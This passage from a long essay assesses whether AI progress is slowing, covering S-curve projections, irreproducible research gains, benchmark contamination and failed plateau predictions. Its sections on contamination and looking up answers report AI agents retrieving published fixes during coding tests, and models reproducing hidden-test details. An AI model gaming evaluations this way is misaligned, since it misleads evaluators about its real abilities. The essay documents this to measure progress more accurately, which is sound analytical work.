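| 0.1 | 2 years |
| 0 | never |

A small improvement in how well a model handles longer tasks can thus move its horizon from hours to years. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* measures models against human success rates, and the figure in its title is more than 800,000 years. Projecting such a curve forward is a problem whether or not that number is right, because growth towards infinity means only that the model's success rate no longer falls faster than people's as tasks get longer, on the tasks in the test.

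### Whether an S-curve would show

None of Epoch AI's eight curves levels off. The pair of separate lines could have revealed a slower pace, but the test had no S-curve with which to estimate a ceiling. Those who do fit one face a problem that more models won't easily solve. If a horizon h follows an S-curve with a ceiling K, then compared with the exponential that it resembled at the start, call it E, it has fallen short by

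h / E = 1 − h/K

At a tenth of the ceiling, the horizon is only 10% below the exponential. Halfway to the ceiling, it is 50% below, still a much smaller difference than the 13-fold range around the estimate for Opus 4.6. The latest model's score therefore can't show whether a ceiling is near.

The doubling time is a better sign of whether a ceiling is near, because on an S-curve it has already doubled by the halfway point. METR's estimates up to early 2026 show shorter doubling times for later periods. Even if Fithian's easy stretch exaggerates the shortening, the data don't show the lengthening that a nearby ceiling would cause.

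Fitting a single S-curve also assumes that no new method appears. In *Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall*, Lovely (2026) describes progress as a relay of S-curves, in which each method slows down and another takes over. The index fits this description reasonably well, since reasoning models pulled ahead while models without reasoning were still slowly improving. But this pattern continues only if researchers keep finding new methods, and past scores can't show whether they will.

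Epoch AI estimates that, if its trend continues, a model that sets a new record around 1 January 2027 will score about 170, with a 90% range of 166 to 176. A record below that range would suggest that progress had slowed, and one above it that progress had accelerated further.

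## Reported gains that disappear under checking

Time horizons and combined indexes are only as reliable as the test results behind them. Since 2019, researchers who reran published experiments have found areas of deep learning where years of reported gains reflected little or no real improvement. Others have found models that had been trained on the test questions or that looked up the answers during the test. Test results can also understate progress, because scores stop rising once models can answer nearly all the fair questions.

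### Old methods that nobody had tuned

Recommender systems choose which films, products or articles to show each user. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 deep learning methods for this task presented at leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven, mostly because code or data was missing. Simple methods, such as finding users with similar tastes, often beat six of the seven. The seventh clearly beat the simple methods but did not always beat a carefully tuned older linear method. On one dataset, recommending the most popular items to everybody put the right item in the top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the neural method.

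A new method can consistently beat its predecessor and still do worse than simpler methods. One of the seven neural methods, from 2018, always did better than another from 2015, but simple methods beat both in most of the tests. Researchers who compared each neural method only with the previous one would have seen steady progress. In a larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones, and concluded that the field had partly stagnated.

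Unequal tuning is the main reason for false gains. Most methods have settings that researchers must choose, and a bad choice lowers the score. A new method can therefore score higher than an older one just because researchers chose its settings more carefully.

| Setting | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70% | 71% |
| 0.1 | 78% | 77% |
| 1 | 71% | 72% |

Suppose researchers try all three settings for their new method and report the best result, 77%. For the old method, they copy the setting of 1 from an earlier paper and report 71%. They have published a six-point gain, although the old method is one point better when each uses its best setting. Anyone who later cites 71% as the old method's result repeats the error.

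Much the same happened in metric learning, which trains a network to give similar descriptions to pictures of the same kind of thing. Papers often claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of older methods. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) found that some of the low scores repeatedly cited for an older method came from an experiment that used a setting of 1, when the best value is usually around 0.1. Many papers also chose their own settings by looking at the test scores. When Musgrave and colleagues gave every method the same network and the same tuning, a method from 2006 scored 68.1% on photographs of birds, and the best of 12 newer methods scored 67.7%. On photographs of cars, the best newer method was ahead by less than four points.

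Some of the reported improvement was real, but it came from the better networks that newer papers often started with. Researchers had credited it to their training methods, which had hardly changed. Before any metric learning, a network called BN-Inception scored 51.1% on the bird images, ten points more than the older GoogleNet.

Pruning shrinks a network by removing parameters, but it is hard to tell whether newer pruning methods are better than older ones. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz et al., 2020) examined 81 papers and found that more than a quarter compared their method with no earlier one, and another quarter compared it with only one. The papers used 195 combinations of dataset and network, and the most common appeared in only 22 papers. Pruning can shrink a network considerably with little or no loss of accuracy, but switching to a better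 network design usually helps more.

### Small changes to the transformer

Researchers have proposed many changes to the transformer, but the most widely used models have adopted few of them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Sharan Narang and colleagues tested more than 40 of these changes under the same conditions. Many brought no improvement, so the gains first reported may have depended on details of the original experiments.

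Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 other changes in models of 1.2 billion parameters. They first trained the unchanged model three times with different random numbers to measure how much its score varied by chance. Six changes seemed to help. But at the usual 5% threshold, about one of 19 useless changes should show an effect by chance, and after a correction for this only two improvements remained. One of the two failed to train properly at 3 billion parameters. The other raised the average score on 12 tests from 48.3% to 49.2%.

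Unequal tuning can hide real gains as well as create false ones. This study may have missed some real gains because it used the same training settings throughout instead of tuning them for each change.

Careful tuning also shrank the reported gains from new optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into parameter changes. Their inventors had claimed that they trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard optimiser. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and Ma (2025) tuned all the optimisers properly and found that the fastest were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion. Ten independent gains of 1.1-fold would still make training 2.6 times as efficient, provided they don't shrink further in larger models.

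### Models that have seen the questions

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in the training data. One way to detect it is to compare scores on the old test with scores on a new, closely matched one. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI had people write GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new arithmetic problems similar in style and difficulty to GSM8K. Unlike *GSM-Symbolic*, GSM1k doesn't reuse the old problems with new names and numbers. Their paper, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, reported that accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K questions tended to lose more. Most of the leading models lost very little, so contamination explained only a small part of their high scores.

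Coding tests are more exposed. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real faults from open-source Python projects, and a model has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. The faults and the original fixes are public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced parts of a fix, sometimes word for word. Gemini did so when given only the problem's ID number. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tested models by giving them the number and a few fragments of the description, without access to the code. Every model showed clear signs of prior knowledge on more than 65% of the problems, and reproduced details of the fix or the hidden tests on more than 18%.

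Such knowledge doesn't always mean that a model has memorised the answer. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an experiment in which models that weren't shown the code named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench and up to 53% of the time in projects outside it. Much of what looks like memory may therefore be good guesswork. On another coding test, *SWE Atlas* (2026), successful solutions by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 shared only about a third to a half of their added lines with the reference solution, so the models didn't copy it wholesale.

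*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) estimates how much contamination can add to a score. The researchers studied four base models, which have finished pretraining but not the later stages of training. After answering a test question, some of these models went on to write out other questions from the same test, with the answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 96% of the problems in the programming test HumanEval. The researchers then recalculated each model's average score over 20 tests, counting every leaked question as wrong.

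| Base model | Reported average | Leaked questions counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last. The recalculation is harsh because it gives no credit for leaked questions, some of which a model might have solved anyway. It cuts ERNIE's score on HumanEval from 100% to 4%, and the model can surely write more than 4% of these short programs unaided. But the researchers counted only exact copies, so they would have missed paraphrased questions. The other three models still score at least 75, so good results don't depend on leaked questions.

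### Models that look up the answer

An agent with internet access can find a published fix during the test, even if it never saw the fix in training. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, tested this on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful attempts, usually from the web. When Cursor hid the project's history and blocked most internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

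Looking up answers can also exaggerate the progress from one model to the next. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test, Opus 4.6 scored 76.3% normally and 76.1% under the restrictions, while Opus 4.8 scored 91.2% and 82.0%. The restrictions therefore cut the gain between the two models from 14.8 points to 6.0. Losing legitimate help, such as online documentation, may explain some of that 8.8-point drop, but retrieved fixes probably explain most of it. Cursor sells a competing model, so it has an interest in the result, but its own model lost even more than Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's models generally lost less.

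### The best of 27 versions

Chatbot Arena ranks models by public vote. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could test several versions privately and withhold the scores they didn't like. Meta privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

Picking the highest-rated of many versions raises the published rating even if all the versions are equally good. If 27 equally good versions get ratings that vary by luck, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest will be on average about 20 points above the true rating. A company that tests only one version gets no such advantage. Counting only votes cast after the release would correct this.

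Access to data gives a longer-lasting advantage. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data. Training on even a limited amount of it could raise a model's score on ArenaHard, a test with similar questions, by up to 112%. Such a model gets better at the kind of question Arena visitors ask, but it may not improve nearly as much at anything else.

### When the test runs out

Progress on SWE-bench Verified seemed to have slowed by February 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI asked experienced engineers to review 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which its o3 model often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of those reviewed. In one, the hidden tests required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned.

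That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the test. If a model can't solve them except by luck or prior knowledge, its score is

s = (1 − f) × a

where f is the share of flawed problems and a is its accuracy on the rest. With f at 16.4%, a score of 74.9% means 89.6% accuracy on the fair problems, and 80.9% means 96.8%. The failure rate on fair problems would then have fallen from 10.4% to 3.2%, or by about two thirds, while the published score barely moved.

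That calculation may overstate progress. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one case it used knowledge of later versions of the software in its reasoning. Part of the six-point rise may therefore have come from contamination by leaked problems. The flawed problems could also make the same score understate progress.

In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) introduced a coding test of the same name in September 2025 and reported a best score of 23.3%. Eight months later the best score was 80.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) that about 30% of the tasks were faulty, and withdrew its recommendation of the test. Some hidden tests rejected correct solutions, while others accepted incomplete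 ones. In one task, the description specified a single space but the hidden test required two.

### How much of the trend these faults explain

On SWE-Bench Pro, most of the reported progress appears to remain after correcting for retrieved fixes. Opus 4.8's restricted score of 73.0% is still about 50 points higher than the best score at launch. Retrieved fixes would account for about a fifth of the rise to 87.1%. This estimate is rough because the two experiments used different harnesses and the restrictions couldn't remove what the model had learned in training.

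Newly written tasks deal with that problem better. Epoch AI says DeepSWE consists of 113 original programming tasks that nobody has submitted to the projects concerned, and that agents attempt them without internet access. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported that GPT-5.5 scored 70% and GPT-5.4 56% in May 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0%, despite getting 39% on SWE-Bench Pro. VentureBeat suggests that some weaker models had been benefiting from contaminated tests, but DeepSWE may also be too hard for them.

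Models soon become familiar with new tasks, too. A benchmark called MaxxBench makes small changes to 89 of the DeepSWE tasks. In a replication for *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% on the original versions and 68.0% on the altered ones. On another benchmark, when asked to list its instructions for a musical exercise, it gave four vocal ranges that appeared only in the hidden tests. But an earlier Kimi model, K2.6, had scored 24% on DeepSWE in May. Even if overfitting caused the whole 15.8-point drop, it would explain only about a quarter of the 60-point gain between the two models. This comparison is rough, because the sets of tasks differ slightly and the altered ones may be harder.

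The faults can matter much more when two models have similar scores. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stricter hidden tests to half of the SWE-bench Verified problems. The top five agents lost 14.6 points on average, the leader fell to fifth, and all of the top 30 changed rank. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that no leaderboard should be trusted unless it publishes its audits and checks for leaks. On ImageNetV2, by contrast, the networks stayed in almost the same order. A lead of a few points on an old public coding test is therefore weak evidence that one model is better, but a rise of 50 points over several generations is too large for the known faults to explain.

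Leaked or retrieved answers would also have to inflate results by a very large amount to overturn METR's trend. If they had doubled Claude Opus 4.6's measured horizon and left GPT-4's unchanged, the true doubling time between the two would be about 159 days instead of 138. Contamination can't explain the solutions to open mathematical problems, because there were no published solutions to leak.

There is strong evidence of stagnation in subfields such as metric learning, but we can infer little from it about deep learning as a whole. To compare methods fairly, Musgrave and colleagues used the same network for every method, and Zhao and colleagues also kept the training data and compute almost identical. Their experiments therefore didn't test the effects of larger networks, more data and more compute, which produced much of the progress elsewhere. They do show that a long list of published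 improvements is poor evidence of better algorithms unless somebody has tuned the old methods as carefully as the new ones.

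## Predictions of a plateau and what followed

Rerunning old experiments can show whether past gains were real, but not whether gains will continue. Critics have predicted for more than a decade that they won't, and tend to mix up three claims. The narrowest is that one method, such as pretraining on ever more text, yields less for each extra unit of compute. A broader claim is that deep learning can't go much further without additions such as explicit rules. The broadest is that progress in AI will stop. Since 2017, the narrowest claim has often been right, while the broadest has always been wrong so far. It is harder to settle whether networks needed added parts.

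### Diminishing returns in 2017 and 2018

In December 2017 Chollet wrote that deep learning had reached diminishing returns in vision and speech, the fields it had transformed. A few weeks later Marcus cited him to support his suggestion that deep learning was approaching a wall. In 2018 Chollet added that progress was the slowest in five years, although roughly a hundred times as many people were working on deep learning as in 2014.

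Filip Piekniewski, a computer vision researcher, went further in May 2018 and predicted another "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest like the one in the late 1980s, when cheap personal computers destroyed the market for specialised AI machines. In his post, which VentureBeat republished as *The AI winter is well on its way* (2018), he pointed out that image networks had stopped improving much once they used about 100 times the compute of the 2012 network. He also noted that cars with Nvidia's self-driving system couldn't drive ten miles without a person taking over, and that an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian. Some of his evidence was much weaker, such as a count showing that the AI researcher Andrew Ng was tweeting less. He said only that the winter would come "perhaps sooner rather than later".

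Chollet and Piekniewski were largely right about image classification. The best error rate on ImageNet was still 11.5% in 2020 and 9.0% in 2026. But Piekniewski had also argued that extra compute helped little without far more data, and that only simulated games could supply that much, when ordinary text could supply it too. Two weeks after his post, OpenAI published the first GPT, and in October 2018 Google released BERT, another transformer pretrained on unlabelled text. BERT raised the best average score on GLUE, a set of language tests, by 7.7 points.

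Piekniewski's other examples were also soon out of date. In his October update in *AI winter* (2018), Piekniewski mocked OpenAI for losing to professionals at the video game Dota 2 and noted that no general program had solved another game, Montezuma's Revenge. Three days later he added that OpenAI had solved Montezuma's Revenge. In April 2019 OpenAI's program beat the Dota 2 world champions, though in a restricted version of the game.

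Leading researchers still had doubts. Mind Matters (2019) reported that at the NeurIPS conference in December 2019, Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas said deep learning did not seem well suited to many of the remaining problems, and Yoshua Bengio said machines learned "in a very narrow way". But investors stayed, and the newsletter article *AI Winter Sets In* reported little sign of a winter that year, even though DeepMind had cost its parent company $570 million.

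GPT-3 appeared in May 2020 with more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2. Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, wrote that this increase did not run into the diminishing returns many had expected. Few people noticed this at first. Gwern (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, recalls that most readers found the GPT-3 paper disappointing because such a huge model had raised test scores only moderately.

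### Driverless cars and radiologists

Optimists made poor predictions in the same years, especially when they gave dates. The forecasts for cars in this table come from Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* (2018).

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2015 | A fully autonomous car on the road in 2018 | Tesla's system still needed a driver's constant attention in late 2018 |
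| General Motors | Driverless cars in 2019 | Missed; GM stopped funding its robotaxi business in 2024 |
| Ford | Driverless cars in 2021 | Missed; the company it backed, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning better than radiologists within five years | No radiologist replaced by March 2022, according to Marcus |

The forecasters had seen systems handle common cases well and underestimated how long the rare ones would take. Piekniewski quotes a person familiar with Waymo's tests near Phoenix, who said that a car could go a whole day without help but that "the edge cases are endless". Piekniewski concluded that Waymo was nowhere near a serious service. That was too pessimistic, because two years later Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area. Its later safety record is good, but its trouble with road works shows that rare cases still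 matter.

Hinton's forecast was wrong by a wider margin. In late 2025, nine years after he made it, specialists still diagnosed difficult scans far more accurately than the best general model. In 2016, Ng forecast that AI could soon automate almost any mental task that takes a person less than a second. Ten years later, one of the best models read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress* (2026). Reading a clock may take slightly longer than a second, but Ng almost certainly didn't mean to exclude it.

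### Marcus's wall in 2022

The best-known prediction of a plateau is Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus in March 2022. He wrote that the scaling laws were observations that might not last, and that they measured how well a model predicts words, not whether it understands them. Research at DeepMind and elsewhere had found that scaling began to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. Marcus therefore thought that deep learning might already be reaching its limits.

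His main positive example was NetHack, a 1987 game in which the player explores a dungeon that is newly generated each time, so a program can't memorise the layout. In a 2021 contest, a program made of hand-written rules scored about three times as high as the best neural network. Marcus concluded that AI needs to manipulate symbols, which means storing information in explicit codes and applying general operations to them, as algebra does. He wanted to combine this with deep learning.

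GPT-4 came out a year after the essay. OpenAI reported that it scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, compared with 85.5% for GPT-3.5, and 86.4% on MMLU, a broad exam, compared with 70.0%. Reasoning and common sense had therefore kept improving. The essay's criticism of truthfulness held up better, since GPT-4 still invented facts, and some leading models of late 2026 still guess when they should admit ignorance. NetHack also remained difficult for some time. On BALROG, a set of game tests from late 2024, the best language model averaged about 1.5% progress through NetHack.

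Later in 2022, Marcus's *What game over for the latest paradigm* added more specific reasons for doubt. One was an estimate that reaching the top of BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, by scaling would take more than a quarter of the electricity the United States used that year. The estimate assumed that methods would stay the same. In June 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 93% on a selection of the collection's hardest tasks, and no training run had used close to that much electricity.

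Marcus also suggested that some skills might not improve with scale at all. He cited a study by Laura Ruis and colleagues that tested whether language models understand what people imply without saying. For example, if somebody asks whether you left fingerprints and you reply that you wore gloves, you mean no. The models of 2022 did poorly at this, but in a 2023 version of the study, GPT-4 did about as well as the average person when the researchers had it reason step by step.

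### Disappointment with Orion and GPT-5

In November 2024 the doubts came from inside the companies. *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* (2024), by the journalist Garrison Lovely in Obsolete, cites news reports that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and might not be any better at coding. Employees blamed a shortage of good text, and said that training Orion on text from older models made it resemble them. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start a rival, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off.

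OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the model's technical improvements were consistent with scaling laws, but that OpenAI discontinued it anyway. So the power law still held. Loss fell by the small amount it predicted, but customers benefited too little to justify the price.

The reports were therefore right that pretraining gave poor returns at the time, but they did not mean that progress was ending. OpenAI had released o1, its first reasoning model, two months before the reports, and it announced the much stronger o3 about six weeks after them. Lovely correctly wrote that returns to pretraining, not deep learning as a whole, seemed to be levelling off. But he also expected AI to improve more slowly than in the previous dozen years, and the measures of ability that cover the next two years show no such slowdown.

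AI as Normal Technology's *Is AI progress slowing down?* argued that it was premature to declare scaling dead and that nobody should trust forecasts from industry leaders who had changed their minds so quickly. An earlier AI as Normal Technology essay had forecast that self-play, in which a model learns from data it generates itself, would rarely bring large gains outside games, though it allowed for exceptions such as code. Reinforcement learning has since brought the fastest progress in code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The forecast was therefore reasonable about where the gains would come, but it gave little idea of how large they would be.

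The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 prompted another round of gloomy headlines. Lovely recalls that *New Scientist* inferred a slowdown from its "modest gains" and that *The New Yorker* asked what would happen if AI didn't get much better. People were disappointed partly because of what they compared it with. By METR's revised estimates, GPT-5's time horizon was about 60 times GPT-4's but only 1.8 times that of o3, which had come out less than four months earlier. OpenAI had already released much of the improvement in stages, under other names. Even the increase over o3 was faster than a doubling every seven months. Epoch AI's index then rose at almost exactly the same rate in the ten months after GPT-5 as in the year before it. By November 2026, an AI model had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

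### What Sutskever and LeCun think is missing

Sutskever explained his view more fully in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Ilya Sutskever — We're moving from the age of scaling*. He said that researchers tried many ideas from 2012 to 2020, then mostly scaled up one recipe from 2020 to 2025 because companies knew that more data and compute would bring results. But he said pretraining data is finite, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He called the new period an "age of research" with big computers. A year earlier he had told Reuters that the 2010s were the age of scaling, so his dates are not very reliable.

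His main complaint was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He compared such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well will probably have the better career. He suspected that laboratories make the problem worse by designing reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the tests on which they want high scores.

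Sutskever thought a better "value function" might make reinforcement learning more efficient. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model that takes thousands of steps learns nothing until it finishes and gets a grade. A value function estimates along the way whether things are going well, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever considered this useful but not essential, since a model could learn the same things more slowly without it.

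Headlines presented the interview as a claim that scaling was over. The Decoder added a clarification from Sutskever to *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) two days after publishing it. He expected current methods to keep bringing improvements without stalling, but thought something important would still be missing. His claim is that current methods need something added, not that they will plateau. He has a commercial interest in this claim, because his company has raised $3 billion, much less than its largest rivals, and hopes to succeed through new ideas.

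Some of this held up the following year. Anthropic credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in its models' abilities, as one would expect in an age of research. But pretraining also recovered, as the steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 shows. The evidence on generalisation is also mixed. Training on one subject often helps little with others, as Sutskever's analogy suggests, yet GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than most people.

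Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, has long held the stronger view that language models can't reach human-level intelligence however large they become. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within about a year, chatbots answered this kind of question correctly. That refutes his example, but not his broader argument that machines need to learn how the physical world behaves from video and other sensory data. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company that would build systems that learn this way. Those systems would also be neural networks, so LeCun objects to training mainly on text, not to deep learning.

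### Smaller models and the Stanford panel

Sara Hooker, who previously led Cohere's research laboratory, asked in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) whether bigger is always better. Her answer in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (Hooker, 2025) was that the relationship between compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. Small models now routinely beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hooker found the same trend in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard. She also argued that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, not what a model can do.

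Comparing models by parameter count alone overstates the first point. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, and Llama-3 8B was trained on far more text than the older models.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| Llama-3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
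| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |

Llama-3 8B has about a twentieth of Falcon's parameters, but its training used about a fifth of Falcon's compute and nearly twice BLOOM's. It still got more from its compute than Falcon did, so methods and data had improved. But better methods also help large models, so a small new model can beat a large old one and still lose to a large new one. Meta reported that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3 scored 82% on MMLU, compared with 68% for the 8-billion version.

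Some of Anthropic's fairly small training runs produced the best models available, which is better evidence for Hooker's doubts about ever-larger runs. It does not support the idea that compute has stopped mattering.

Hooker also sat on the panel for Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which publishes a report every five years. The 2026 report says that scaling brought the main advances in generative AI since 2021 but is running into limits on data and compute, so the frontier is moving towards reasoning and towards compute used while answering, according to *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026). *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the panel expects smarter algorithms and smaller models to matter more. The panel also found that AI was "not yet paying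 its way", because the benefits did not show up in economic statistics or companies' returns.

The panel did not predict a plateau. It called the pace of the past five years unprecedented and said the next five would be just as surprising if that pace continued. Stanford HAI's earlier *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that AI capability "is not plateauing", as quoted in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. This doesn't conflict with AI100's description of the limits of one method, because the Index was describing what models can do.

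AI100's view of pretraining may already need revising, because OpenAI published steeply falling pretraining losses later the same month. The study has been too cautious before. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026) announced a talk in which the panel's chair, Michael Wooldridge, planned to examine why insiders in the field had underestimated in 2021 how far scaling the transformer would go.

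### Whether symbolic tools did the work

Marcus says that critics misread his 2022 essay. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, he said he had argued that scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence. He compares language models to the fast, automatic side of human thought and classical AI to the slow, deliberate side, and thinks AI needs both. He thinks the recent gains came largely from the kind of additions he had called for. According to You On AI's *Gary Marcus*, he holds that adding reasoning steps and tools to neural networks "accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI".

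This argument has some merit. When a model runs a program, part of the work is done by a machine that manipulates symbols exactly, and the proof checker Lean is symbolic too. Search, another classical method, can improve performance a great deal. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted in Lovely's 2024 article, said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds improved it as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

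The usual reply is that these systems are still trained networks. A reasoning model learns by reinforcement to write out its steps, and its output determines when a program runs and what the program does. It has no hand-written rules for algebra. Two results at the International Mathematical Olympiad help distinguish these explanations. In 2024, Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard with help from symbolic tools. Its systems worked in Lean and, for geometry, combined a language model with a symbolic engine. In 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold-medal standard with models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without such tools.

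Marcus was therefore right that scaling up pretraining alone would not be enough and that tools would make networks more useful, but wrong to think that networks could not learn to do much more of the reasoning themselves. His complaint that networks are unreliable has held up better than either side's explanation of why. Even with tools and long reasoning, models still invent facts, misread clocks and overlook basic errors in their own work.

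### One method after another

Researchers keep trying new ideas. The gains from each one follow an S-curve and eventually level off, but overall performance keeps rising steadily if another idea takes over in time, as reasoning models did in 2024. Lovely says the predictions of a plateau failed because critics treat this series of advances as a single one.

His precedent is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. For decades people predicted its end, citing a physical limit such as the wavelength of the light used to print circuits. They were often right about the limit, but engineers moved to another technique, and the doubling continued for roughly half a century.

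But the argument depends on timing. Suppose each method multiplies the length of the tasks a model can do by ten over two years, at a constant rate, and then stops helping.

| Year | Next method always ready | Each new method a year late | No further method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 32 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 100 | 32 | 10 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

In year 2 the three cases are identical, so the record up to then can't show which one will follow. A delay of one year between methods lengthens the average doubling time from about 7 months to 11. In the middle case, a critic who announced a plateau in year 3 would be wrong by only a year.

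Moore's law is also a selective precedent, because people remember it for how long it lasted. Lovely himself notes that it has slowed to a doubling about every three years, and the magazine Asterisk reports that it has already stalled by some measures of chip performance. The clock speed of ordinary processors rose as impressively until about 2004, then almost stopped rising because faster chips produced too much heat. Engineers found other ways to make computers faster, but none restored the earlier growth in clock speed.

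Lovely accepts that nobody knows when AI progress will stop. His argument is a good reply to anyone who infers a general halt from the limits of one method, but it can't support a forecast by itself, since any slow period could count as a gap between methods. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) find a similar fault in the claim that new abilities will emerge unexpectedly as models grow. No result can refute that claim because it leaves out which abilities will emerge and when. A believer in successive S-curves would have to say how long a gap could last before it counted as a plateau.
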